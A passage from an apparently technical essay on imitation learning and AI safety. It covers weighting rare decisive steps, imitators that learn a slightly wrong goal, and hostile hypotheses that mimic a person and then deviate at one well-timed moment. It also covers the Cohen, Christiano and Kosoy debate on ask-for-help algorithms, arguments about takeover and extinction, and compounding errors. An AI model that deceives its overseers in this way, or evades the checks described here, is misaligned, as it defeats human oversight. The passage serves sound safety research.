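When the imitator could see its speed, adding earlier images lowered its average prediction error but made its driving worse. The weighting fixed this but did no better than leaving out the earlier images. When the speed was hidden, the imitator needed those images to estimate it, and the weighting gave a clear improvement.

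Giving rare actions more weight worked worse than no weighting, which is direct evidence that an action's rarity is not a reliable measure of how much it matters. A sharp turn of the wheel is rare, but once the turn has begun, most of it can be predicted from the previous frame. Starting to brake matters much more, even if braking is common.

When shown the speed, the weighted imitator was more accurate than the unweighted one at changes of course and slightly less accurate elsewhere. Its average error on recorded driving was slightly higher, but it completed more trips. So in driving too, choosing the imitator with the lowest average error would have meant choosing the worse driver.

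The imitator also failed by leaving out behavior. Wen and colleagues measured how well a driver's actions could be predicted from its own earlier actions. With the speed shown, the average prediction error was 40% lower for the ordinary imitator than for the demonstrator, so the imitator's actions were too predictable. With the weighting, the error was 26% lower than the demonstrator's.

The method works only because changes of course in driving are usually responses to something important. Wen and colleagues warn that it could also heavily weight random errors in the recorded actions. When they made the weights too steep, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane.

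Search can help in robotics as well. Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, started with an imitator trained to make its behavior hard for a detector to distinguish from the demonstrator's. Most methods discard the detector after training, but Qi and colleagues used it to estimate how good several possible actions would be. Planning this way raised a simulated walking robot's score from 3,847 to 4,403, compared with 4,585 for the demonstrator. When the researchers added misleading information to the robot's observations, the imitator's score fell to 2,052 without planning but only to 3,891 with it.

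However, this robot takes the candidate action with the highest predicted reward. That reward is a stand-in for the demonstrator's aims, and avoiding such stand-ins was one of the main reasons for imitating people. The chess programs have a milder version of the problem because they weigh the predicted result against the human policy.

### Tokens where reasoning forks

No engine can score every word of written reasoning, so researchers have used the model's own uncertainty as a guide to which words matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) studied language models that learn to reason by receiving rewards for correct answers. It measured the model's uncertainty about each token by the entropy of its prediction, and called the most uncertain tokens "forking tokens" because different choices there lead the reasoning in different directions.

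For Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the researchers compared ordinary training with training in which only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy counted. They concluded that these tokens were the main source of the gains in reasoning. Training on the remaining 80% may have had little effect or even done harm, particularly in the two larger models.

This suggests that a minority of steps accounts for most of what such training can improve, but it doesn't show that imitators make most of their errors there. If a model is nearly certain of a token, it chooses the same one in almost all of its attempts, so the reward can't show whether another token would have been better, however important the choice was. Low-entropy tokens may contribute little simply because the model rarely tries alternatives.

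A model can have lower uncertainty but higher error. The perfect model of the insurance clerk has an entropy of 0.469 bits, while the imitator that drops most of her referrals has an entropy of 0.08 bits. Someone who looked for mistakes only where entropy was high would flag the perfect model and miss the bad one. The copycat driver also errs where it is most confident, at a red light that is about to change.

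A fork may also have no effect on the outcome. A student can often solve a geometry problem with either algebra or a diagram. A good imitator should be uncertain about which she will choose, but either choice leads to the right answer.

### Pivotal steps that are easy

There is also good evidence against the idea that imitators do worst at pivotal steps. McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted chess positions by how much lower the probability of winning was after the second-best move than after the best one. Maia's accuracy rose as this difference grew, that is, as the choice mattered more. When only one move is good, it is often obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece. Carlson likewise reports that engine evaluations didn't improve the prediction of checkmates, which end the game, because Maia-3 already found them.

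Holding the brake at a red light is similar. Letting go at any moment could cause a crash, but the right action is the same as in the previous frame, so even a model that only repeats its previous action gets it right.

But accuracy is an imperfect measure of imitation error. Even a perfect imitator often fails to match the person's move when two moves are equally good. In the earlier example of the tempting blunder, the imitator's likeliest choice matches the person's move 98% of the time, although the imitator blunders five times as often as she does. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) makes the related criticism that move accuracy ignores the natural variability of human choices. Allie may illustrate the problem. Its accuracy rises sharply near the end of a game, but its human opponents repeatedly complained about its blunders at that stage.

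People may also behave more consistently when the stakes are high. Pilots use checklists, and many organizations require a fixed procedure for expensive or dangerous decisions. A written rule makes behavior easier to imitate, even if the rule seldom applies.

Chess players may choose more regular moves when they have more time to be careful, but an imitator can predict most of that regularity only if it also searches ahead. For players rated around 1900, Jacob and colleagues' imitator without search predicted 53.0% of moves in games of three minutes per player, and 53.7% in games of 15 minutes with 15 seconds added per move. With search, it predicted 53.9% and 55.9%. The samples of slow games were small, so the exact difference is uncertain.

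### When rare, costly and consequential coincide

These cases differ in whether the step is rare, whether predicting it takes much computation, and whether it matters.

| Step | Rare | Much computation | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recapturing a piece | No | No | Yes |
| Holding the brake at a red light | No | No | Yes |
| Moving off when the light turns green | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choosing between two equally good moves | No | Sometimes | No |
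| Avoiding a natural move that loses by force | Usually | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows that involve a clear failure, the green light and the losing move, a simple default predicts the person well nearly everywhere but fails at the step that matters. The driver's default is to repeat the last action, and the chess player's is to make the natural-looking move. A learner can lower its average loss a lot by learning the default, and learning the exception would lower it only a little more.

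The exception also takes a lot of computation to predict if the person has to work out that the default fails. Whether she does so depends on her skill. Search barely improved predictions of weak chess players and amateur Go players, probably because those players often make the natural move too. It helped most with experts, who are also the people most worth imitating in a system meant to solve hard problems.

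The damage then depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A strong opponent rarely lets a chess player recover a lost piece, but a clerk who overlooks a question in one email can answer it in the next. None of these studies measures what share of an imitator's total excess loss falls on irreversible steps. They show that small changes in average loss can accompany large changes in results, which would happen even if errors at irreversible steps were only a modest part of the total.

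Whether an imitator of the insurance clerk makes mistakes on the rare, consequential claims may depend on how she decides which ones to refer. Suppose she refers a claim because she compared two documents and noticed that the dates can't both be right. Most files look normal and deserve approval, the comparison takes effort, and the company may never recover a payment it should not have made. An imitator with little computation would probably approve the claim. If she instead refers every claim that has no signature, an imitator may learn the rule from a few examples, however rare and expensive such claims are.

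## Wrong goals, hostile hypotheses and asking the person

A learner short of data, capacity or computation makes errors on whatever it failed to learn, and some of those errors may matter. Two other failures would cause errors at consequential steps more directly. The imitator might learn a goal slightly different from the person's, or training might settle on a hostile hypothesis of the kind that runtime penalties are meant to exclude.

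### A goal that is slightly wrong

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2019 that imitating people may be unsafe because people plan. A flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn that many human decisions come from planning, but it probably won't learn exactly how the person plans. For instance, if the person looks only a limited time ahead, the imitator might learn the same kind of planning without the limit.

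Suppose a shop manager sets prices to earn as much as possible each month. An imitator that learned to maximize the shop's earnings with no time limit would choose the same price on most days, because the prices that earn the most in a month usually also earn the most over many years. But if a rival opened nearby, the manager would match its prices, while the imitator might sell at a loss for a year to drive the rival out of business.

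Such errors are rare because the two goals usually lead to the same action. They are also likely to be consequential, because the imitator departs furthest from the manager's behavior when doing so most advances the wrong goal.

A preference for simplicity could favor the wrong goal for a long time. Suppose leaving out the time limit makes the description of the manager 20 bits shorter, and the wrong model loses 5 bits of that advantage on each day when the two goals imply different prices. Four such days would cancel the advantage, but if they come once in 10,000 days, that would take about 110 years of daily prices.

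*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers a more extreme version of Krueger's argument. In this version, "accomplish X" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so the imitator comes to pursue X optimally, which for many goals would involve taking control of humanity. Cohen and Hutter object that a predictor has to fit the whole record of the person's behavior, and that a model would be cumbersome if it described the person as human in most settings and as an optimal planner in a few special ones. They add that nobody has ever planned optimally in this sense, so even very thorough human work is easy to distinguish from optimal planning.

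This is a convincing reply to the extreme version, because the hypothesis that the shop manager will do anything to raise earnings makes wrong predictions on the first ordinary day. But the model without a time limit predicts ordinary days correctly. Krueger has also suggested that a neural network might learn first that people plan and only later how limited their planning is, which would leave a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make any small correction that improves its predictions, but it can do so only if the record contains cases where the correction matters.

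### Well-timed deviations

A hostile hypothesis may have a goal nothing like the person's. It predicts her correctly, perhaps for years, and then gives a high probability to something she would never do, when doing it would make a large difference. Added behavior like this increases log loss very little even when it occurs at random. If it is a single well-timed deviation, the hostile model scores exactly as well as the correct one until the deviation happens, so no comparison on past data can tell them apart.

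In his critique of amplification, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated how slowly random checks would expose a predictor whose deviations are spread thinly. Suppose a system of people exchanges a quadrillion messages, and altering a billion of them would corrupt its output. A hostile predictor then needs to assign altered messages only a millionth of the probability, which raises its loss by about 0.0000014 bits per message.

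If the developers compare the bad predictor's predictions with a million genuine messages, they get only about 1.4 bits of evidence against it, or odds of 2.7 to 1. Seven million messages give odds of about 1,100 to 1. With a million predictors to choose from, some bad ones would look good by luck, so Yudkowsky raised the requirement to 14 million messages. He thought the developers might need that many for each bad predictor separately. He also assumed that a person thinks for a day about each message, so 14 million messages would take about 38,000 years of human work.

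Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples per bad predictor would probably be enough. A deviation concentrated at one moment is easier to catch than one spread thinly, if someone compares several predictors before acting. The hostile predictor and the correct one disagree completely at that moment, so a single answer from the person shows which is wrong.

### Asking when the models disagree

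*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) developed this idea into an algorithm with proofs. The imitator keeps many models of the person and follows these steps each time it has to act.

1. It updates the weight of each model by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the person chose herself.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose in advance.
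3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It acts according to these lowest probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the imitator of the insurance clerk has two models with equal weight. The correct one predicts that she will approve 90% of claims and refer 10%, and the other predicts 99% and 1%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it approves 90% of claims, refers 1% and asks her about the remaining 9%.

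The imitator might also consider a hostile model that has predicted the clerk perfectly so far but, on one claim, is certain that she will delete the file. The correct model gives deletion zero probability, and the hostile model gives zero to every other action. The lowest probability for each action is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to ask the clerk. She approves or refers the claim as usual, and the hostile model's weight falls to zero.

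As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. When it asks her to choose, her choices add at most her own probability of taking that action. So at any single step, no action can be more than twice as likely as it would be if she were acting herself.

The algorithm protects much less well against missing behavior. In the example with two models, 1.9% of claims go to the supervisor instead of 10%. The imitator refers 1%, and the clerk refers another 0.9% when asked. The imitator corrects this as it learns. Each answer from the clerk provides an average of 0.208 bits of evidence against the wrong model, which is the excess loss calculated for this pair of models at the beginning. If α is one millionth, the imitator drops the wrong model after about 96 answers, or roughly 1,070 claims.

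For very rare behavior, the same correction could take an extremely long time. Suppose the person does something once in 10,000 steps and a rival model predicts it once in a million. The accurate model and the rival hardly disagree, so the imitator asks about once in 10,000 steps, and each answer provides only 0.0005 bits of evidence. The imitator would need about 38,000 answers, which would take nearly 400 million steps, and the behavior would be almost entirely absent during that time. A record of 38,000 of the person's own steps, collected beforehand, would provide as much evidence.

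Taking the lowest probability also matters when another program searches for good actions while staying close to the imitator, as the Diplomacy program did. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models. If a model with a weight of one millionth is certain of an action that the person would never take, the average gives that action a probability of one millionth. A program penalized for its distance from the imitator would incur a penalty of about 20 bits for taking the action, which a large enough reward could outweigh. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) concludes that staying close to a Bayesian imitator does not reliably control an advanced agent. It recommends staying close to the imitator that asks for help, but that approach is still too demanding to compute exactly.

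### The theorems and the travel agency

The proofs by Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, meaning that the correct model is among those the imitator considers. If the correct model has prior weight *w*, the imitator always keeps it with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, so α should be far below *w*.

A second theorem limits the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |*A*| is the number of possible actions, then

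expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |*A*| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12).

The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate. Even a steady 1% would eventually make the sum exceed any limit. The theorem allows infinitely many questions, as long as they become rarer. Another theorem shows that the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the person's if it always keeps the correct model.

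The remaining two results concern whole sequences of events and need a further assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call fairness. An action must have the same effects whether the person or the imitator chose it, and the person must not behave differently depending on who chose earlier actions. Under this assumption, the KL divergence from the imitator to the person over *t* steps grows no faster than *t* to the power 2/3, so its average per step goes to zero. This is the *reverse* divergence, which heavily penalizes the imitator for doing things the person would not do. Cohen and colleagues note that no event will happen only under the imitator, though some may happen only under the person.

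The theorem on unlikely events limits how probable an event can be when the imitator acts. The less likely the event would have been with the person acting throughout, the lower the limit. The limit falls to zero as the event's probability under the person does, but it may fall much more slowly, roughly as one over the cube of a logarithm. The theorem covers cases in which the imitator always keeps the correct model. Unlike earlier theory, it doesn't assume a maximum loss, so it is suitable for disasters that people take great care to avoid.

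To test the algorithm, Cohen and colleagues simulated an employee of a travel agency who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. She answers four yes-or-no questions for the team that finds the restaurant, about whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and a photogenic look. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client leaves if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under the client's own.

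The simulation ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a recommendation in about three eighths of them. Over 20 runs with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee about 487 times on average, with a spread of 53, and no client left. It therefore handled about 96% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations by itself. At step 1,000 of one run, the leading model gave one combination of answers for the second client a probability of 0.22. Other models that the imitator still kept gave it probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.11.

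The test results were far better than the theorems guarantee. With 17 possible actions and equal prior weights, the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum can't exceed 32,768 in 32,768 steps anyway, so the theorem rules out nothing at this scale. The limit on unlikely events is similarly loose, since with these settings it falls below 1 only for events whose probability when the employee acts is less than one in 10 to the power 2.7 × 10¹⁹. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

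The test was also easy in some respects, because the employee was always among the models and no rival model was hostile. But it resembled a dangerous situation in one way. A client who always demands a Michelin star leaves after a single restaurant without one, so the imitator had to avoid even one instance of that added behavior.

### How the number of questions grows

Michael Cohen announced the method in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and Christiano responded with a case in which any safe imitator would have to ask the person very often. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible models of a person, one of which is correct, and 1,000 decisions that could each be catastrophic. On every decision, one model disagrees with all the others. In 999 cases the model that disagrees is wrong, but in the other it is correct, and following the majority would cause a catastrophe.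 Nobody knows in advance which case that is, so the imitator may need to ask up to 1,000 times.

The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to one over the prior weight of the true hypothesis. That number is manageable if the prior weight is one in 1,000, but if describing the person took even 100 bits, it would be about 10³⁰.

Cohen accepted the reasoning and said that the limit he had proved was worse still, but he considered the case unrealistic. He argued that at first, at least half of the plausible models would predict any given observation wrongly. Each answer would rule out roughly half of them, so a 100-bit description would need about 100 answers. Christiano agreed that this would hold for a while, but thought it would stop once only capable hostile models were left, each of which almost never errs.

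Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who studies the mathematics of AI alignment, replied with a way to ask fewer questions. Let δ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the correct model, and ε an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all hostile models. In the simplest version, the person chooses between two actions and every model makes a definite prediction. The algorithm considers only the models that have made no mistake so far. It takes an action if the total prior weight of the models that predict it exceeds that of the models that predict the alternative by more than ε, or if no remaining model predicts the alternative. Otherwise it asks the person.

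An action that leads by more than ε would still win if every hostile model were removed. When the algorithm asks the person, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer removes about half of the remaining weight. This can happen about log₂(1/ε) times. After that, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. The table applies this to a correct model with a prior weight of one in a million, ignoring constant factors.

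| Combined weight of hostile models | Approximate number of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 23 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 |

The last row is close to Christiano's case, where bad models have nearly all the weight. Kosoy's algorithm helps only if hostile models start with little weight compared with the correct one. It also assumes that a predictor without hostile models is safe and that asking the person never does harm. Christiano accepted the result for people who always act predictably. For people whose choices vary, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of ε/δ, because a hostile model could shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error.

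Christiano thought ε/δ could easily be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model of the world takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if the correct model needed 100 bits more than an effective hostile one. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model needs fewer bits. A hostile model has to predict what the person would do and also contain a rule for when to depart from it, so the part that predicts her behavior should be simpler than the whole.

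Christiano answered that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole, since a short program might generate a much longer one and then run it. Similarly, a hostile model could contain a general reasoning method that derives the person's behavior, and this might take fewer bits than describing her directly. Christiano added that if Cohen were right, one could use the simplest model without further protection. Cohen agreed, and said he expected to be right but was working on the problem in case he wasn't.

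Cohen also pointed out that weight alone doesn't determine the number of questions. Even if a single hostile model has a billion times the weight of the correct one, one answer rules it out when it deviates. Christiano replied that if one hostile model is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, about 2¹⁰⁰ variants of it should be shorter too, since one can add useless bits to a program. Cohen wasn't sure that the variants would be so easy to describe. He also suggested that many of them would deviate at the same important moments, so one answer could rule out many at once. Christiano doubted this for capable models.

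Neither side had a way to measure these weights. The number of questions also depends on how small an increase in risk is acceptable. Christiano estimated that it would take at least on the order of 100 questions to keep catastrophe at most 1% more likely than if the person were acting, and noted that a large tree of imitations may need a far smaller margin.

### When the person is not among the models

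Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ from her in some way. They suggest that one possible set of models is all linear-time programs, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the history. Like the speed priors, this set formally allows a very slow model of the person, but a set usable in practice would need a much tighter time limit, which might exclude the correct model.

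Suppose the person who stops to think on 100 of a million answers is imitated using only models that aren't allowed enough computation to reproduce that thinking. If these fast models make different guesses on a hard answer, the imitator will usually ask, and the person supplies the right one. But if every fast model assigns 98% probability to a natural-looking answer that she would reject after some thought, the imitator won't ask and will give that answer 98% of the time. The chess and driving errors resemble the second case, since all the fast models could easily share a simple default such as the natural-looking move.

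More answers from her may not correct the error. Bayes' rule compares the models only with one another, so if they all give an answer the same probability, their relative weights don't change. The method can therefore miss errors that all the models share, though it detects those they disagree about.

The protection against hostile models also weakens. A correct model is very unlikely to lose most of its weight to a rival, so the imitator is very likely to keep it. An honest but imperfect model has no such guarantee. If it loses 5 bits on each hard answer, and a rival has a quick way to predict those answers, the honest model drops out after ten of them even with α at 10⁻¹⁴. If the rival were hostile, there might be no honest model left to disagree with it. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator will rarely cause a bad event if the best available model rarely does, but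 they haven't proved it.

Neural networks raise a similar problem, because training usually produces one network instead of a weighted collection. In the discussion under the announcement, Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave very similarly, so they might make the same mistakes. He had at first objected that the paper assumed the problem away, but withdrew the objection after others explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process.

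Running many models also takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky had described an early plan of Christiano's that compared a million predictors. In their exchange, Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable. He considered even a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless, and had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors in general. A human also may not always be available to answer. Christiano asked whether many imitators might all stop and wait for a human at once, which could be dangerous.

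An agent can decide when to ask without a collection of models. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a human mentor when its situation is unlike any it has met before. They assume "local generalization", which means the agent can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but less reliably the less similar they are. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

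The guarantee weakens when situations differ in many ways. Over *T* steps with *n* dimensions, the limit on the total shortfall grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). With ten dimensions and a million steps, this is about 530,000, so the limit on the average shortfall per step has fallen only by about half. Some rare, consequential situations also look ordinary. An insurance claim with two dates that can't both be right looks much like a normal one, and the agent would ask about it only if its measure of similarity gave enough weight to the contradiction.

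### Why extinction may be unlikely anyway

Cohen and Hutter argue that even imitators without these protections would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Advanced imitators will probably imitate people well, so a convincing argument that they would cause extinction would need careful justification at every step.

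Cohen and Hutter then reject six arguments that it could happen anyway, including Krueger's. Christiano presented one of the six in 2016 as possibly correct. In this argument, a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are generating the record it is given. The beings would reproduce a person's behavior until a false prediction could influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world, and this person's record, from among all the worlds worth influencing. The hypothesis that the record comes directly from one of those worlds explains the same data without the beings, so it should be simpler.

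In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a different possibility, that a neural network might contain a part with its own goal, which leads the network to imitate people during training and act differently later. Cohen and Hutter answer that another part of the network must already compute what the person would do. During training, the part with its own goal can then do nothing useful except approve that result, and a constant "yes" would work just as well. Further training should therefore replace the part or put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built and is less clear if the two parts share parameters. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this *could* happen, and illustrated it with systems trained by reward.

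How convincing the basic argument is depends on what it means to imitate people well. If it means a low average loss, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an imitator can have an excellent average and still do something disastrous once in a million steps. However, unrelated errors seem unlikely to add up to a takeover. A takeover would probably require many steps that serve the same inhuman purpose, and only a wrong goal or a hostile hypothesis is likely to produce those. For these cases, Cohen and Hutter rely on their replies to the six arguments. If the replies are right, hostile models should also start with less weight than correct ones, and the imitator that asks for help would need to ask far fewer questions than Christiano feared.

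Nobody has had total control, so there is also no record of what a person would do with it. An imitator in that position would have to extrapolate, and some people would probably use such power very badly. Cohen and Hutter's claim that very few would accept extinction still seems right, but people who would reject extinction could still abuse power in other ways.

Lesser errors are much harder to exclude in this way. Almost any imitation of a person would avoid causing extinction, but plenty of people have started a ruinous price war or approved a fraudulent claim. An imitator that does either at the wrong moment may imitate one particular careful person badly and still look entirely human. The argument also concerns systems that act as a person would, whereas amplification combines many imitated people to do things no person has done.

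## How errors add up when many imitated steps are chained

An error rate that hardly matters in one answer can be ruinous in a scheme that needs thousands of answers. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the result, then *N* steps fail with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

A chain of ten steps, each with a 1% error rate, fails about 9.6% of the time. A chain of a million steps, each with a one-in-a-million error rate, fails about 63% of the time. A tree of 121 imitated people who each err 1% of the time fails 70% of the time. For the tree to fail only 1% of the time, each imitated person could err only about once in 12,000 answers.

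### Random errors and errors tied to inputs

Systematic errors don't follow this formula, because they recur whenever the same kind of input appears. Suppose an imitator runs 10,000 chains of ten steps and gets 1% of all steps wrong, or 1,000 steps. The number of ruined chains depends on how those errors are spread across the chains.

| Where the errors fall | Chains ruined | Chance that a ruined chain fails again if rerun |
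|---|---|---|
| At random | 956 | 9.6% |
| On every step of 1% of the chains | 100 | 100% |
| On one kind of step that can turn up in any chain | 956 | 100% |

The second row might describe an imitator that fails every question about foreign tax. It ruins far fewer chains than random errors would, but any chain that includes such a question always fails. The third row might describe an imitator that always converts currencies wrongly. Its errors are just as consistent, but they ruin as many chains as random errors would. Errors tied to particular inputs therefore ruin fewer chains than random errors only if the difficult inputs tend to occur in the same chains.

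The difference between scattered and concentrated errors grows with the number of steps. A thousand projects of a million steps each, with one error per million steps, contain about a thousand errors. If a single error is enough to ruin a project, these ruin about 632 projects when they fall at random, but only one when they all occur in the same peculiar project.

Whether a language model agent fails seems to depend heavily on the task. METR, which evaluates AI models, has agents attempt the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that in 83% of these sets of attempts, either all the attempts succeeded or all of them failed. If the attempts had failed independently, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets.

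### When one mistake leads to others

A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. An imitator learns from the situations the person encountered, and one wrong action may put it in a situation she never faced. For example, if an imitator trained on a good driver's record lets the car drift toward the edge of the road, it faces a view that the record hardly contains.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose the person always takes the same action in the same situation, and the imitator errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in situations she would have met. After its first mistake it never gets back on track, so every remaining step is lost. In a chain of *T* steps, a mistake at the first step costs *T* steps and has probability ε. A first mistake at the second step costs *T* − 1 steps and has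 probability ε(1 − ε), and so on:

expected steps lost = *T*ε + (*T* − 1)ε(1 − ε) + (*T* − 2)ε(1 − ε)² + …

Since 1 − ε is at most 1, the sum is at most ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2, which is at most *T*²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this short version of the argument. The table uses an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Steps in the chain | Steps lost if the imitator recovers at once | Steps lost if it never recovers |
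|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by ten if the imitator recovers and by about 89 if it doesn't.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that loss does grow quadratically in some problems. But if the person could recover from any single mistake after losing at most *u* steps, the total loss is at most *uT*ε, where ε must now be the error rate in the situations the *imitator* gets into. To collect data on those situations, their method, DAgger, runs the imitator, asks the person what she would have done at each point it reached, adds her answers to the record, trains again and repeats. It beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

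### When longer chains need not be worse

Foster and colleagues showed that ordinary training on log loss can avoid the quadratic cost without any such questions. Their proof treats a whole chain as a single example. Until the person and the imitator first disagree, they are in the same situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere along the chain is the same whichever of them is acting. For a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, this leads to the bound

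loss in payoff ≤ 8*R* × ln(2*M*/δ) / *n*,

where *R* is the largest possible payoff from a chain, *M* is the number of candidate models, *n* is the number of complete chains in the record, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, 14,000 recorded chains keep the loss below 1% of *R*. The length of the chains doesn't appear in the formula at all.

This is compatible with the failure formula at the start, because the error rate per step can fall as the chain gets longer. With 14,000 chains in each case, chains of ten thousand steps contain a thousand times as much data as chains of ten steps. The error rate would not fall if the developers recorded only single steps and later joined them into long chains.

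The result also requires that the candidates include the correct model and that the same model apply at every step. If payoffs accumulate from step to step, both *R* and the loss grow with the chain's length. A person whose choices vary is harder to imitate. If payoffs also accumulate, the number of recorded chains needed can grow with the square of the length, even if the imitator can ask her questions during training. The number grows only in proportion to length if no single action changes the total later payoff by much.

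Foster and colleagues tested imitators on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the imitators noticeably worse. In a third test, the imitator had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and it got worse as the series got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this decline to the demonstrator, since longer series take a more complex model to represent.

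Things are worse if the correct model isn't among the candidates. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, compared the model that training picks with the best one available, using a measure of distance between whole chains. In bad cases, the chosen model's squared distance from the demonstrator is larger than the best model's by a factor of about the chain's length. If the best candidate had a squared distance of 0.0001, training on chains of 1,000 steps might pick one with a squared distance of around 0.1. They proved that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can have this problem. Another method avoids it but takes too much computation to be practical. The correct model can be missing, for example, when a strong teacher is distilled into a weak student, which amplification relies on. It would also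 be missing if a hard cap on computation excluded the person's deliberation.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a joint. For such actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a more pessimistic result in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*: in some problems, the imitator's error when it acts exceeds its error on the demonstrator's record by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if a deviation grows by 10% at every step, one millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

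The theorem is surprising because its examples look harmless, with a smooth, predictable demonstrator and a physical system that tends to damp out disturbances by itself. But an imitator that reacts to every small deviation can amplify it. The theorem covers imitators that are smooth, respond only to the current situation and don't randomize in complicated ways. It also assumes that the demonstrator's record doesn't cover a wide enough spread of situations.

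Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, studied two ways to keep errors from growing exponentially. If the system is stable by itself, the imitator can choose several actions at a time and carry them out without observing the results in between, which gives it fewer chances to amplify a deviation. Otherwise, the developers can add random disturbances while the demonstrator is acting, so that the record shows her recovering from them. Both methods provably work under their respective assumptions.

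### How well a tree fits these assumptions

A tree of questions and answers resembles the easy cases in some ways and the hard ones in others.

| Assumption | Does a tree of imitated people satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Actions are continuous | No, people exchange text |
| One model serves at every step | Yes |
| The person always acts the same way | No |
| The candidates include a correct model of the person | Probably not |
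| The record contains complete chains | Not for trees too large for real people to staff |
| One mistake spoils everything that follows | Only along the same branch |

Because words are discrete, the exponential result doesn't apply directly. A small change in a question's wording can still change the answer a lot.

The last row makes a large difference to drift. A badly worded question can mislead everyone below the person who asked it, and a wrong answer can mislead everyone above the person who gave it, but two people in separate branches never see each other's work. In the 121-person tree, which has four levels of delegation, the average person has about 3.5 people above her and 3.5 below. In a single chain of 121 steps, the average step has 60 after it. The work spoiled by drift grows roughly with the square of *N* in a chain, but only with *N* times the number of levels in a tree.

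A tree protects its final answer less, because any mistake is at most four people away from the top and can get there quickly if nobody notices it.

### Language models on long tasks

Recent tests of language models show how some of these mechanisms combine. The models weren't imitating a particular person, so the tests are evidence about long chains of steps, not about how accurately models imitate people.

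*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) begins with the case where each step succeeds or fails independently. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the longest task that a model completes with probability *s* has about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

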